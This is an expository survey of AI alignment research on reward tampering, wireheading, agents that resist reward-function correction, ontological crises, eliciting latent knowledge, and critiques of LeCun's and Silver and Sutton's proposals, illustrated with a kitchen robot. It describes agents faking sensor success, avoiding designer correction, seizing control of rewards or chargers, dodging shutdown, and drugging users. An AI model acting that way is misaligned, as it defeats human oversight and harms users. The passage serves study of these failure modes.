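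This loss of information can discourage an agent from cheating. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent may need the observations it shares with the reward function to make its own decisions. If the kitchen robot's reward comes from a separate ceiling camera, the robot can cover that camera without losing any information it uses, so it has a stronger incentive to cheat.

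### Scoring the whole history

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, removed the reward signal and gave the agent its own utility function. His observation-utility agent applies this function, U, to the complete history h of its actions and observations:

score of a plan = Σ P(h | plan) U(h)

The history includes the robot's own actions, so U can give 0 points to any evening when the robot taped over its lens, even if the image shows a clear table. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent lacks this protection because its utility depends only on observations.

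In principle, a reward function over histories can make tampering pointless. Everitt and colleagues prove that such a function exists if some fixed policy reliably does the task, because the function can give reward only when the agent follows that policy. In one of their examples, the agent gets its reward only if it steps up, steps right and then stops. As they point out, it would usually be easier to program that policy directly. A more useful function would have to reward success in situations the designers never imagined and withhold reward for every way of faking success.

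Dewey also considered designers who can't write the utility function themselves. Their agent starts with several candidate functions and learns from experience how probable each one is:

score of a history = Σ P(U | h) U(h)

Suppose the kitchen robot has two candidate value functions, one that ignores broken cups and one that subtracts 5 points for each. The hurried plan scores 9.0 under the first and 7.65 under the second, while the careful plan scores 8.1 under both. The robot picks the careful plan once it is more than two-thirds sure that broken cups count. Evidence about the household can change the robot's goal without a reward signal, but someone still has to write the candidates and the rule for updating their probabilities.

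### Scoring the modelled world

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) begins with an example from Hibbard's own thinking. He couldn't see his dogs, but he was confident that they were resting in the kitchen and judged that they were reasonably happy. He was evaluating his mental model rather than what he could see. He also knew that a film on television was make-believe, so watching it didn't change his beliefs about the real world.

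His remedy has two steps. The agent first infers the model that best explains its history:

q = the program that maximises P(h | q) × ρ(q)

Here P(h | q) is the probability that program q would produce the history, and ρ(q) is a prior probability that favours shorter programs. The agent then computes utility from the states inside that model:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z)

Each z is one possible history of the model's internal states. For the kitchen robot, z might specify whether the table is clear. The utility of an evening is then 10 points times the probability that the table is clear, given everything the robot has done and seen.

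Hibbard tests the idea on a small world with a switch that the agent can observe directly. The switch keeps its position for four steps and then takes a random one. The agent guesses the next position at every step and gets 1 point if the modelled switch matches its guess. An agent that watches the switch is certain about three steps in four and guesses at random on the fourth, so it averages 0.875 points. If it overwrites its observations, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5, so it leaves them alone. If the score compared the guess with the observation instead, the agent could make them match every time and average 1 point.

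Accurate information is valuable to this agent because uncertainty lowers its expected utility. The protection therefore weakens as uncertainty disappears. Hibbard notes that an agent with an accurate model gains nothing from further observations in a fully predictable environment. He supports the remedy with examples but doesn't prove that it works for a broad class of agents.

Now give the kitchen robot its roll of tape. It can cover the lens with the photograph by step 1.

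| Plan | Scored on the predicted image | Scored on the modelled table |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the table carefully | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Clear it hurriedly | 7.65 | 7.65 |
| Cover the camera | 9.0 | 0 |

The world model predicts that the dishes will still be on the table behind the photograph, so covering the camera adds nothing to the score. This works only if the model correctly predicts the effect of the tape. A model that has never encountered a covered lens might process the photograph as a view of the table. If it then predicts a clear table with a probability above 0.9, covering the camera again gets the highest score. The fault is now a prediction error, which the robot could correct with experience of covered lenses. Hibbard's later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), accepts the dependence on an accurate model but adds that inaccurate models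 cause much simpler disasters. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

The robot also has to use its present model to predict where the dishes will be. If it instead scores what it predicts it will believe after covering the lens, any action that will fool it gets a high score.

### A good predictor can leave out what matters

Hibbard's first step selects the model that best explains the agent's history, without considering utility. The chosen model may therefore lack a variable that the second step needs.

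Suppose the household wants plates free of bacteria, and the robot has only a camera. A model that describes plates by their appearance can predict every image without representing bacteria. Adding bacteria makes the program longer, and under Hibbard's prior each extra bit halves its prior probability. A model that is 20 bits longer is therefore preferred only if it makes the observed history about a million times more likely. If bacteria never affect the images, including them won't make the history any more likely. The utility function then has no variable for bacteria to use, or it uses the closest available one, such as whether a plate looks clean.

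Everitt and colleagues state that tracking progress on the task improves a model's predictions only if some possible future observation would reveal that progress. In their example, an agent on a grid can tape small pictures of diamonds to its own lens. It sees the real diamonds first and can remove the pictures later, so it will predict its observations better if it remembers where the real diamonds are. Designers can also reward the agent only when the evidence is clear. If the robot gets its points only after a test strip shows that the plates are clean, it has a reason to use the strips, and representing bacteria then improves its model's predictions. The robot could fake the strips, though, so the model also has to represent how they work.

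The objection applies to approximate models as well as incomplete ones. In *Not All Errors Matter* and in the log example by Lee and colleagues, the evaluator was perfect, but the model's errors about the few details that mattered still led to bad choices. Training the world model to predict rewards too, as in TD-MPC2 and MuZero, encourages it to keep information relevant to the reward. But flaws in the reward data can then affect which information it keeps, and those data may come from the camera that the robot can cover.

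### Today's scorer or tomorrow's

An agent can also tamper with the scorer itself. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular series of moves. Everitt and colleagues note that a capable agent could use this bug to set its own score directly.

Whether an agent has a reason to do this depends on which reward function it applies to its imagined futures. Let Rₖ be the function in place now, at step k, and Rₜ the one that will be in place at a later step t. The agent can add up either

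Σ Rₜ(sₜ), which scores each future state with the function in place at that time,

or

Σ Rₖ(sₜ), which scores every future state with today's function.

Everitt and colleagues call the second method **current-RF optimization** (RF stands for reward function) and trace it to a 2007 proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. This method removes the direct benefit of tampering, because a new function can't add points to a total that the old one computes. Tampering still has an indirect effect, since a new reward function would change what the agent does later, and the agent may or may not take this into account.

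Suppose the designers left cups out of the kitchen robot's reward function, and someone is waiting at the door to correct the function before the robot starts work. The robot can accept the correction, avoid it, or install its own reward function that gives 100 points at step 1 whatever happens. With that function, it would have no reason to touch the dishes. None of these three choices takes any time.

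| Choice | Future function | Today's function, robot foresees its changed behaviour | Today's function, robot ignores its changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the correction | 8.1 | 8.1 | 9.0 |
| Avoid the correction | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Install its own function | 90 | 0 | 9.0 |

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) calls these three kinds of agent hedonistic, realistic and ignorant. The hedonistic robot installs the generous function. The realistic robot protects its current function from changes by its designers or itself, because it foresees that a corrected robot would choose the careful plan, which scores lower under the current function. The ignorant robot plans as if it would keep pursuing its current goal whatever happens to the function. It therefore rates all three choices equally and has no reason to resist a correction or to tamper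 with the function.

Hibbard proves a result that applies to the realistic robot. An agent that modifies itself only when this strictly increases its expected utility, as measured by its current utility function, will never change that function. The proof assumes that nothing in the environment can read or alter the agent's program. The result holds whether the utility function is designed well or badly. In the online discussion *value learners and wireheading*, a commenter remarks that we call such loyalty to a past self's values forward thinking if we approve of those values, and self-sabotage if we don't.

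Everitt and colleagues compare the agents in a grid where they can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward function wrongly favours rocks. The user corrects it when the agent passes by, and the agent can change the rewards itself by stepping on certain tiles. The best hedonistic agent makes rocks and diamonds both valuable and collects both. The realistic agent avoids the user and the tiles and collects rocks. The ignorant agent does nothing to avoid the user, so the user corrects the reward function and the agent collects diamonds as intended.

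The ignorant agent looks safest, but it also won't protect a good reward function from an accident. It may also waste effort by pushing rocks into the goal area and then clearing them out after a correction it could have expected. Everitt and colleagues say the better choice depends on whether protection from accidents or openness to correction matters more. They suggest that the learning algorithm may already determine which kind of agent results. Q-learning, which trains its estimates on the next action it rates highest, may produce agents that ignore future changes to the reward function. Some variants of SARSA, which trains on the action the agent actually takes next, may produce agents that allow for them.

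Their guarantees also require that the contents of the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can read the reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. For agents that foresee their own changes, the reward function must also carry no information about what will happen in the world. Otherwise the agent might alter it just to see how the user reacts.

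### Learning the scorer without steering it

An agent that learns its goal from people, as Dewey's second agent does, can't keep its current scorer unchanged, because it is supposed to improve that scorer. But if the agent can influence what it learns, it might steer its learning towards a goal that is easy to satisfy.

Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to prevent this. In direct learning, the agent tries to maximise the reward function that the user intends, and treats everything the user says as evidence about it. Flattering or deceiving the user doesn't change the intended function, so the agent gains nothing by corrupting the evidence. It does gain from getting better evidence. This incentive is usually helpful, but it could lead the agent to interrogate the user by force. Direct learning also needs a rule for how likely each piece of feedback is under each possible intention.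 The agent never observes the true intention, so the designers have to supply the rule, and a bad rule can make the agent dismiss a correct instruction as uninformative.

The other way is to use the reward function that the user would have given if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as standing next to the user and waiting. The agent can't change that reward function by acting differently. But it needs a good causal model to work out what the user would have said, and it may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made in the hypothetical case.

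Human values also change, sometimes because of what an agent does. In *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, Hibbard (2015) considers an agent that scores events by the values of the people around it. If it always uses their latest values, it can keep up with changes, but it also has an incentive to make people easier to please. If it uses their values from a single moment, and its designers periodically move that moment forward, its plans conflict with its design and it may try to remove the updates.

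Hibbard's answer is to use the values people held just before each action, and then check whether the action changed them. The agent compares how people before and after the action rate the same events:

change = value according to people afterwards − value according to people beforehand

Suppose the household would have given an untidy kitchen 2 points, but after the robot spends a week persuading them, they give the same kitchen 8. The change is 6, so the persuasion scores 0. In the strictest version, an action loses its whole score if the change is positive at any later time. Looser versions use the average or the trend. Hibbard doesn't claim to prove that this works, since the agent has to generalise from past actions to new ones. The rule could also be too strict. Teaching someone to enjoy cooking would score 0 because it makes some evenings more valuable to them.

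### What reward data cannot settle

Current-RF optimization assumes the agent has a reward function it can apply to imagined states. Many agents receive only the rewards and have to work out what produces them. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that the data do not settle an important question.

Suppose a device watches the kitchen and sends the robot 10 points whenever it detects a clear table. The robot might hypothesize that it gets points for clear tables, or that it gets points whenever the device sends them. As long as nobody interferes with the device, both hypotheses predict the same rewards, so even a million evenings of evidence would not change their relative probabilities.

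The robot can settle the question by covering the device's camera once. If the score depends on the table, the robot loses that evening's 8.1 points. If it depends on the signal, covering the camera earns 9.0 points instead of 8.1, so the robot gains 0.9 points every evening from then on. With 1,000 evenings ahead, weighted equally, the test is worthwhile if the robot gives the signal hypothesis a probability above about 0.9%. The test will support that hypothesis, because the rewards arrive through the device. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would take control of its reward and then try to protect that control from people.

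The argument assumes that the agent thinks of the signal hypothesis, gives it more than a negligible prior probability, can test it without losing much, and plans rationally about what it could learn. To keep control, the agent must also be able to outmanoeuvre anyone who tries to stop it. The assumption about the prior probability is open to doubt, because a trained network could have a strong bias towards simple goals in the world, such as clear tables. If the robot in this example gives the signal hypothesis a probability of one in a million, the test isn't worth losing a single evening. Critics such as Alex Turner dispute an earlier assumption, that training with rewards produces an agent that aims at reward.

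The calculation shows why good behaviour during training is weak evidence about what an agent has learned to value. An agent that values tables and one that values signals behave identically until they can safely cover the camera.

### When the model's concepts change

An agent that scores the modelled world needs a way to find the relevant things in its model. In Hibbard's proposal, designers provide specifications, which can be text such as "John Smith is healthy", images or sounds, and the agent looks for a matching structure in whatever model it has learned. If it finds no match, it either fails or keeps learning in case a match appears later.

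A reward function that matches a model's representation can also stop matching it when the model is retrained. In a minimal example from Everitt and colleagues, a model represents 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), but after retraining it represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that reads these numbers in the old order now encourages the opposite behaviour, although the world hasn't changed and the agent's beliefs are just as accurate.

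The problem is harder when the new model divides the world differently. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that uses classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms aren't basic objects, its utility function refers to things that the model may no longer contain. De Blanc calls this an **ontological crisis**, where an ontology is the set of states and objects that a model uses to describe the world. Defining utility on observations would avoid the crisis, because the agent's senses stay the same when its model changes, but it would bring back the incentive to manipulate those senses.

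De Blanc's solution is to translate the new states into the old ones and then apply the old utility function:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(old state | s) × U_old(old state)

The translation φ gives each state in the new model a probability distribution over states in the old one. To find φ, the agent also constructs a translation in the other direction and adjusts both until each model can be used in place of the other. If the agent translates a state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there and translates that result back, it should get nearly the same answer as it would by predicting directly in the new model. The two models should also predict similar observations. De Blanc measures the remaining mismatch with the KL divergence.

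His test case is an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. It believes the corridor has four squares, then discovers there are five. The best translation matches each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one. The new middle square corresponds to each of the two old middle squares with probability about one half. The right end keeps a utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, as we would expect.

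A different goal makes the result less clear. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the translation would give the second of the five squares a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. This turns uncertainty about what the goal means into a partial score, and nothing in the method shows that the designers would have wanted this.

The method also matches states only by the observations they lead to and how they respond to actions. If two old states are the same in both respects, swapping them doesn't change the calculation, even if one is worth 1 and the other 0. De Blanc presents the method as a starting point. It covers only models with finitely many states and takes too much computation for large ones. Even in the corridor, the search sometimes ended with inferior translations, and the figures come from the best of ten attempts.

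A utility function may refer to objects that the agent's model of the world later describes differently. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky separates this problem from the question of what a utility function should contain by imagining an agent that maximises the amount of diamond in the universe. Diamond has a fairly clear definition: carbon atoms each bonded to four others. But if the agent starts with atoms as basic objects and later learns about protons and electrons, it has to identify carbon in its new model. It could look for nuclei with six protons, which works well for ordinary diamond. However, it got that rule from a theory connecting atoms to protons and electrons, and the next change to its model may not come with such a theory.

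John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that human values make this difficulty unavoidable. People care about latent variables, which they infer rather than observe directly, such as whether a friend is happy. These variables belong to people's models of the world. An AI with a different model may have no variable for a friend's happiness, and if people are wrong about how the world works, a variable they care about may correspond to nothing real. Demski's beauty detector is a related case. If the agent scores events, as Demski proposes, it can assign a utility to "my friend is happy", but it still has to work out which states of its model make that sentence true.

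Designers can specify the goal by example, as in V-JEPA 2-AC, where the goal is a picture that they can encode again after any retraining. This easily handles the swapped numbers, but it can't express a goal that a picture doesn't show. Recent experiments also leave open the harder question of whether a model would keep representing a human concept in the same way as it goes on learning. Wang and colleagues could tell which errors mattered because they had built a world that twelve labelled numbers describe completely. The latent states of TD-MPC2 and V-JEPA 2 have no such labels, and good performance on a fixed task doesn't show that a concept's representation would stay the same during further learning.

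Another approach is to extract what the model represents from its internal state. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A thief could steal the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI's world model might represent the theft even though the people watching see a diamond. The paper's aim is to train a reporter, a second network that reads the model's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

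The training examples have to come from cases where people know the answer. Two reporters could fit all of them. One reports what the world model represents, and the other predicts what a person looking at the camera image would say. They give the same answers until something happens that the world model represents but the person can't see.

That happens when the kitchen robot covers the camera. The first reporter's answer is that the dishes are still on the table, which would give a score of 0. The second reporter's answer is that the table is clear, so the robot gets its 9.0 points.

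## Why a good score is hard to specify

Suppose the kitchen robot's world model is accurate, its value function makes no mistakes, and its score depends on the table itself instead of the camera image. Someone still has to decide which states earn points and how many. A natural mistake is to give points for useful steps as well as for the result.

### Paying for means as if they were ends

A half-cleared table is worth nothing in itself, but it has a high value because a clear table usually follows. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study what happens when a reward function includes some of that value. Their smallest example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". In kitchen terms, with one choice of numbers, it looks like this:

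| State | Points per step | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a meal to end | 0 | If the robot is ready to work, a 1% chance of a half-cleared table at the next step, otherwise more waiting |
| Half-cleared table | −1 | The robot either finishes the job or leaves the table as it is |
| Clear table | 100 | Back to waiting, whatever the robot does |

The aim is to maximize the average reward per step over the long run, without discounting. A robot that always finishes the job takes about 102 steps per round, 100 of them spent waiting, and earns 99 points per round, or 0.97 per step. A robot that leaves the table half-cleared forever averages −1 per step, the lowest average any policy can get.

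Suppose the designers want to encourage progress, so they give a half-cleared table 5 points instead of −1. Finishing the job earns 105 points per round, or 1.03 per step, but stopping halfway earns 5 at every step. The robot therefore stops halfway, which gives it the lowest possible average by the designers' real standard. Any reward above 0.99 for the half-cleared table has this effect, so an error of two points is enough to cause it, even with a prize of 100 for finishing.

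Marklund and colleagues define the mistake, which they call conflation, as a mixture:

proxy reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

Here β is the degree of conflation, between 0 and 1. Value means the total amount by which future rewards exceed the long-run average under the best policy. Only differences in value matter, so we can set the value of waiting to 0. The half-cleared table then has a value of 97.1 and the clear table 99.0. With β at 0.03, the proxy gives 1.9 points for a half-cleared table and 100 for a clear one. Under the proxy, stopping halfway earns 1.9 points per step and finishing earns 1.0, so mixing 3% of value into the reward function is enough to produce the worst policy.

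The main theorem generalises this calculation. For any fixed degree of conflation, however small, the best policy under the proxy is the worst one in reality if the prize is large enough and the chance of leaving the waiting state is small enough. The proof uses a prize above 9/β², which is 10,000 for a β of 0.03, but a prize of 100 can be enough, as in the calculation.

The trap arises because, in this environment, the robot can't often return to the most rewarding state but can stay as long as it likes in a state with a high value and a low reward. In a busier kitchen, with a 10% chance of a meal ending at each step, a round takes only 12 steps on average. If a half-cleared table still earns 5 points per step, finishing earns 8.75 points per step, so the robot finishes. We therefore can't tell whether a reward function is safe without knowing where the agent will use it.

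The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to future work, and they don't expect real reward functions to be exact mixtures of reward and value. But designers have run into similar failures. In a boat-racing game, an agent got points for hitting targets along the course and learned to circle through the same targets without finishing the lap. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for moving closer to its goal, so it rode in circles around the goal.

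The progress bonuses described earlier avoid this, because neither circling nor staying put earns anything overall. Another option is to reward each action by its **advantage**, which is its value minus the value of the best action. In the kitchen example, finishing has an advantage of 0 and leaving the table half-cleared has an advantage of −1.97, so the robot gains nothing by stopping. W. Bradley Knox and colleagues noted in 2024 that rewarding exact advantages leaves the best policies unchanged, but in their tests, agents trained on approximate advantages did poorly.

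Rewards for useful steps are popular because they speed up learning. Marklund and colleagues mention that evolutionary biologists often give the same explanation for why animals find food and play rewarding in themselves, although both contribute only indirectly to reproduction. LeCun proposes giving machines similar drives.

### LeCun's fixed cost and trainable critic

The cost module in LeCun's architecture has two parts. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, adds their outputs to get a single number, which he calls energy:

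energy = intrinsic cost + critic's forecast

The **intrinsic cost** measures how bad the present or predicted state is in itself. The agent's designers hard-code it, and learning does not change it. The critic estimates the intrinsic costs still to come, which makes it a value function with the sign reversed. It learns to predict these costs from past states, using the agent's memory of those states and the costs that followed them.

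The agent plans by looking for actions that keep the energy low. All the modules are differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a small change to each motor command would change the energy of the predicted future. It adjusts the whole plan to lower the energy, and repeats this until it finds no further improvement. If the actions are separate choices instead of continuous movements, it can use dynamic programming, which builds the best plan from the best solutions to smaller parts of the problem.

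LeCun suggests that a robot's intrinsic cost, which measures its discomfort, could rise when its battery is low, when it overheats or when it handles a dangerous tool. The cost could fall when the robot stands up, when it meets a new situation or when people nearby are happy. These drives are supposed to produce walking, curiosity and empathy without anyone programming them directly. Meta AI also lists violating hard-coded behavioural constraints as a cause of immediate discomfort.

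The argument that such an agent can be steered rests on the division between its fixed intrinsic cost and the parts that learn. The intrinsic cost determines what the agent ultimately tries to do, and LeCun keeps it fixed so that the agent can't drift towards bad behaviour. The parts that learn affect only how well the agent pursues its drives. Another module, the configurator, prepares the others for the task at hand. It can point the critic towards a subgoal and also modulate the intrinsic cost, so the fixed wiring alone doesn't determine which drives matter at a given moment.

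V-JEPA 2, named after the joint embedding predictive architecture that LeCun proposed in the same paper, has since put part of the design into practice. But it scores predicted outcomes only by their distance from a picture of the goal, with no terms for hunger, curiosity or empathy. Its success in controlling robots therefore supports LeCun's ideas about world models but tells us little about whether an intrinsic cost would make an agent kind.

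### Drives that give an agent reasons to seek control

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) accepts that the architecture could lead to powerful AI. He objects that LeCun describes the intrinsic cost in a few sentences, without code or an argument that it would work. Byrnes argues that engineers who followed this description would probably get an agent that was indifferent to people and had reasons to escape their control.

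His argument starts with hunger, pain and curiosity. An agent that dislikes a low battery, its version of hunger, has a reason to make sure it can always recharge. If it dislikes pain, it has a reason to stop people from causing it. If it is curious, it may not want to depend on people for new things to do.

Suppose the kitchen robot loses 10 points whenever its battery goes flat, and the household forgets to charge it one evening in twenty. If it relies on the household, it loses an average of 0.5 points per evening. If the robot could get control of the charger through a one-time effort that lowers its score by 3 points, it would make up that loss in six evenings. A robot that plans for a single evening would leave the charger alone, but one that plans for a month would take control of it.

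Byrnes argues that removing the three troublesome drives wouldn't solve the problem, and that an agent may need curiosity to learn at all. Almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interruptions, so an agent that wants to design a better solar cell has the same reasons to seek control. AI safety researchers call this **instrumental convergence**.

Treating AI systems well may not be enough to make them good colleagues. Many people who feel hunger, pain and curiosity are excellent colleagues, but most people also value kindness and friendship for their own sake. Byrnes points out that sociopaths don't, though they feel hunger and pain like everyone else. Treating a sociopath kindly doesn't make him kind, and he may cooperate only as long as it benefits him.

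This part of the argument shows that an agent has a reason to seek control, but not how strong that reason is. A large enough penalty for taking the charger would outweigh it. The agent must also plan far ahead, foresee what people will do and be able to stop them. A robot arm that moves a cup towards a picture does none of this, but Byrnes is concerned with agents that could do scientific research.

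Marklund and colleagues describe a less familiar reason an agent might avoid shutting down. Suppose its designers want it to shut down, and its reward function gives points for steps towards doing so. The agent could collect those points indefinitely by never finishing. In the usual argument, an agent stays on as a means to some other goal, but here it earns reward directly for staying on.

### A score for kindness

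LeCun also proposes drives that should favour people, such as enjoying their company and praise and disliking their pain. An agent with both kinds of drive would have to weigh them against each other, and nothing in the proposal ensures that the social drives would outweigh the others. Byrnes adds that nobody knows how to write the social drives.

Since LeCun doesn't give the details, Byrnes guesses at them. People watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with people, whether it is in their company, whether anyone nearby is feeling joy, whether someone is praising the robot, and whether someone is in pain. A weighted average combines the ratings, with pain counting against the total. A network learns to predict this average from the video, and engineers then freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost.

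An agent could earn an excellent score by strapping people to beds and giving them a constant supply of heroin. They would be with the agent, apparently joyful and free of pain, and they might keep thanking it. Byrnes doesn't conclude that the agent would certainly do this. Not everyone seeks out heroin, even though it would be intensely pleasurable. The agent's behavior depends on two learned functions that connect the raters' answers to its decisions.

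The frozen network has to generalize from the ratings to scenes that no rater has seen, and the critic has to generalize from that network's scores to plans that nobody has carried out. Both may fail far from their training data, and an agent that can invent new technology will consider plans very far from it. Because the agent searches for plans with good predicted scores, it also tends to find plans that the network or the critic scores too favorably. In one of Byrnes's examples, an agent that enjoys films of happy people starts making its own and discovers that certain strange textures please it far more than any real happiness.

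Experience corrects the critic's errors, but only after the agent has carried out a bad plan. The frozen network's errors are never corrected, because LeCun keeps the network fixed to prevent drift.

In the comments on the essay, one reader objects that the intrinsic cost would receive the world model's latent state, not raw video. Byrnes agrees that this might help with unfamiliar scenes, but the raters would then have to label states they can't read. If the agent is thinking about someone who is physically comfortable but distressed, the right label may depend on whether it is thinking about the comfort or the distress. The world model also keeps learning, so a fixed cost function could stop matching its representations, as in the example of the swapped numbers.

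Another commenter suggests training separate networks to translate the model's states into text, and letting the world model change slowly enough for people to keep up. The commenter estimates that its higher-level concepts might have to stay roughly the same for five years at a time. That would keep the cost function matched to the model, but it would severely limit an agent whose main strength is learning. A third suggestion is to train a network on large amounts of ordinary video, and then on a modest number of ratings. Byrnes considers this standard practice. It would probably improve the ratings of familiar scenes, but he doesn't think this step is the hard part.

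The designers could also penalise unfamiliar plans, an approach similar to the uncertainty penalties discussed earlier. Byrnes sees some promise in this, though he expects simple versions to prevent the agent from learning new things or doing research. He also mentions a way around both learned functions. If researchers could interpret the trained critic well enough to see what it scores highly, they could compare that directly with what they intended.

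The most encouraging reply is that human brains already solve the problem. Something in most people's brains makes kindness rewarding, so some mechanism must exist. Byrnes often uses this argument, but he doesn't consider it conclusive. The mechanism might work only in a child who grows up with a human body, in a human community and at human speed. Sociopaths also have human brains, which suggests the general architecture isn't enough without the right drives.

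The critique identifies a missing part of the proposal and gives reasons to doubt one way of filling it in. It doesn't rule out an intrinsic cost that works. Byrnes asks researchers to find one before they build the rest, because otherwise they might learn to make powerful agents years before they learn to make them kind.

### Rewards from the world, adjusted by the user

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton expect future agents to learn mostly from the consequences of their own actions. At present, they argue, people often judge a language model's answer before anyone has seen its effects. For example, an expert who rates a cake recipe after only reading it is predicting a result that someone could report by eating the cake. They call measurements of results **grounded rewards**, and their examples include exam results, heart rate, energy consumption and carbon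 dioxide levels.

They argue that such rewards would let agents surpass human experts, because an agent trained on expert ratings can't discover a strategy that the experts underrate. But no single measurement covers everything a user might ask for. Their solution is a reward function that adapts to the user. It could be a neural network that takes in the agent's dealings with the user and the environment and outputs a single number. If someone asks to get fitter, the simplest version might be

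reward = w₁ × heart-rate score + w₂ × hours of sleep + w₃ × steps taken

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each measurement counts. The agent learns to maximise the reward, while a second process uses the user's feedback to adjust the reward function. A small amount of feedback could therefore guide a large amount of independent learning.

Silver and Sutton see safety advantages in this arrangement. An agent that keeps learning could notice that people are upset and change its behaviour. Users could also gradually correct a bad reward function. In a standard thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips uses up all of the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton argue that signs of human concern would change the reward function before that happened. Physical experiments also take time, which might limit how quickly such systems could improve themselves. Silver and Sutton acknowledge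 that long periods of independent action leave people fewer chances to intervene, and they don't guarantee perfect alignment.

Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees with much of the earlier paper's forecast about how AI will develop but rejects its plan for controlling AI. An agent can raise the number of recorded steps by attaching the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker, and the hours of sleep by drugging the user. A more capable agent could force the user to exercise. If the goal is for the user to do well in a Spanish exam in five years, the agent could bribe the examiner.

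A small example shows when adjusting the weights can help.

| Plan | Steps (thousands) | Hours of sleep | User's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourage walks and a regular bedtime | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Shake the tracker and drug the user | 20 | 9 | 1 |

If the reward counts only steps and sleep, the second plan scores higher with any positive weights, because it is ahead on both. The designers can put the first plan ahead by adding the user's rating to the reward. With a weight of 1 each for steps and sleep and 2 for the rating, the first plan scores 33 and the second 31. But if the agent can force the user to give it a rating of 10, the second plan is ahead on all three measures.

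Byrnes imagines a reward function that combines 100 measurements, and calls it a "100-dimensional snake pit" because he thinks every combination would be dangerous. His examples don't prove this. Whether a safe combination exists depends on what the agent can do. A fitness app that can't tamper with the tracker or threaten anyone might behave well with the weights above. They would fail only if the app became able to fake or force the rating.

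### Correction by trial and error

Silver and Sutton rely on people to notice problems and correct them, as engineers do today when they train an agent, watch what it does, switch it off if something goes wrong, change the reward function and try again. Byrnes expects this to work for a while and to keep producing impressive and profitable systems. He thinks it will fail when an agent plans well enough to treat correction as another obstacle to plan around.

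The realistic agent in the previous section would resist such a correction, but the ignorant one would have no reason to. Silver and Sutton need an agent that accepts correction and learns from people's reactions without controlling them, but they don't explain how to train one.

The reward function and the learned value function can also conflict. Many people avoid addictive drugs they have never tried, although the drugs would produce a large reward in their brains. On Byrnes's account, the learned value function gives taking the drug a low value, and this determines what they do. Some people with an addiction go further and take medication such as naltrexone, in effect editing their own reward function to match what they value. We usually approve of this in people, but for an AI's designers it means that even a well-chosen reward function might not determine what the agent tries to do.

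Byrnes thinks current language models behave in a friendly way despite these difficulties mainly because they learn to imitate human text, where predicting the next word and writing it are the same skill. For an agent that learns from rewards, predicting what someone will do and doing it are separate skills. If it watches someone queue for ice cream, it learns how to get ice cream and what that person wants, but this doesn't make it care about either.

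The contrast may be less sharp in practice. Silver and Sutton's own example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about a hundred thousand human proofs and then generated a hundred million by itself. An agent could begin with human text and acquire human habits from it. It is unclear how well those habits would survive long training on other rewards.

One precaution is to reward only short-term results, such as the user's fitness over the next hour. The agent then gains little from taking control, because most of the benefits would come too late to count. But it also can't plan a long research project, which is much of what Silver and Sutton want it for. MONA, a training method from other researchers at DeepMind, is designed to avoid plans that people can't understand, whereas Silver and Sutton hope for strategies that no person would have thought of. Byrnes finds MONA too limiting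 but agrees that long-term planning makes agents more dangerous as well as more capable.

A commenter wonders whether companies will have to solve the problem anyway, because an agent that cheats on its reward isn't very useful. Byrnes expects companies to use ordinary trial and error to correct the cheating they can see. He doesn't think they will learn much this way about an agent that can hide its cheating.

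In December 2025, Byrnes called for a field of "reward function design", and in July 2026 he published notes on aligning AI through human-like social drives. His essay on Silver and Sutton already contains one of the technical ideas. He thinks the human brain's reward function responds partly to a person's thoughts, as well as to what happens to the body, and he calls such reward functions "non-behaviorist". With one of these, an agent's reward could depend on whether it is thinking about a friend's happiness or about how to fake it.

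Basing reward on an agent's thoughts would address cases in which two agents behave identically for different reasons. But the reward function would have to read those thoughts correctly even as they changed, so it would face the difficulties Byrnes raised about latent states. He says he doesn't yet know how the brain does this.

### Learning the score from people's choices

If people can't write down a reward function, an agent might infer one from what they choose. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, sets out the usual method. A person watches two short clips of behaviour, A and B, and picks the better one. The method assumes that

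P(person picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

where R is the total reward in a clip. If the rewards are equal, the person picks A half the time. A lead of 2 points raises this to 88%, and a lead of 4 points to 98%. Training then finds the reward function that makes the recorded choices most likely.

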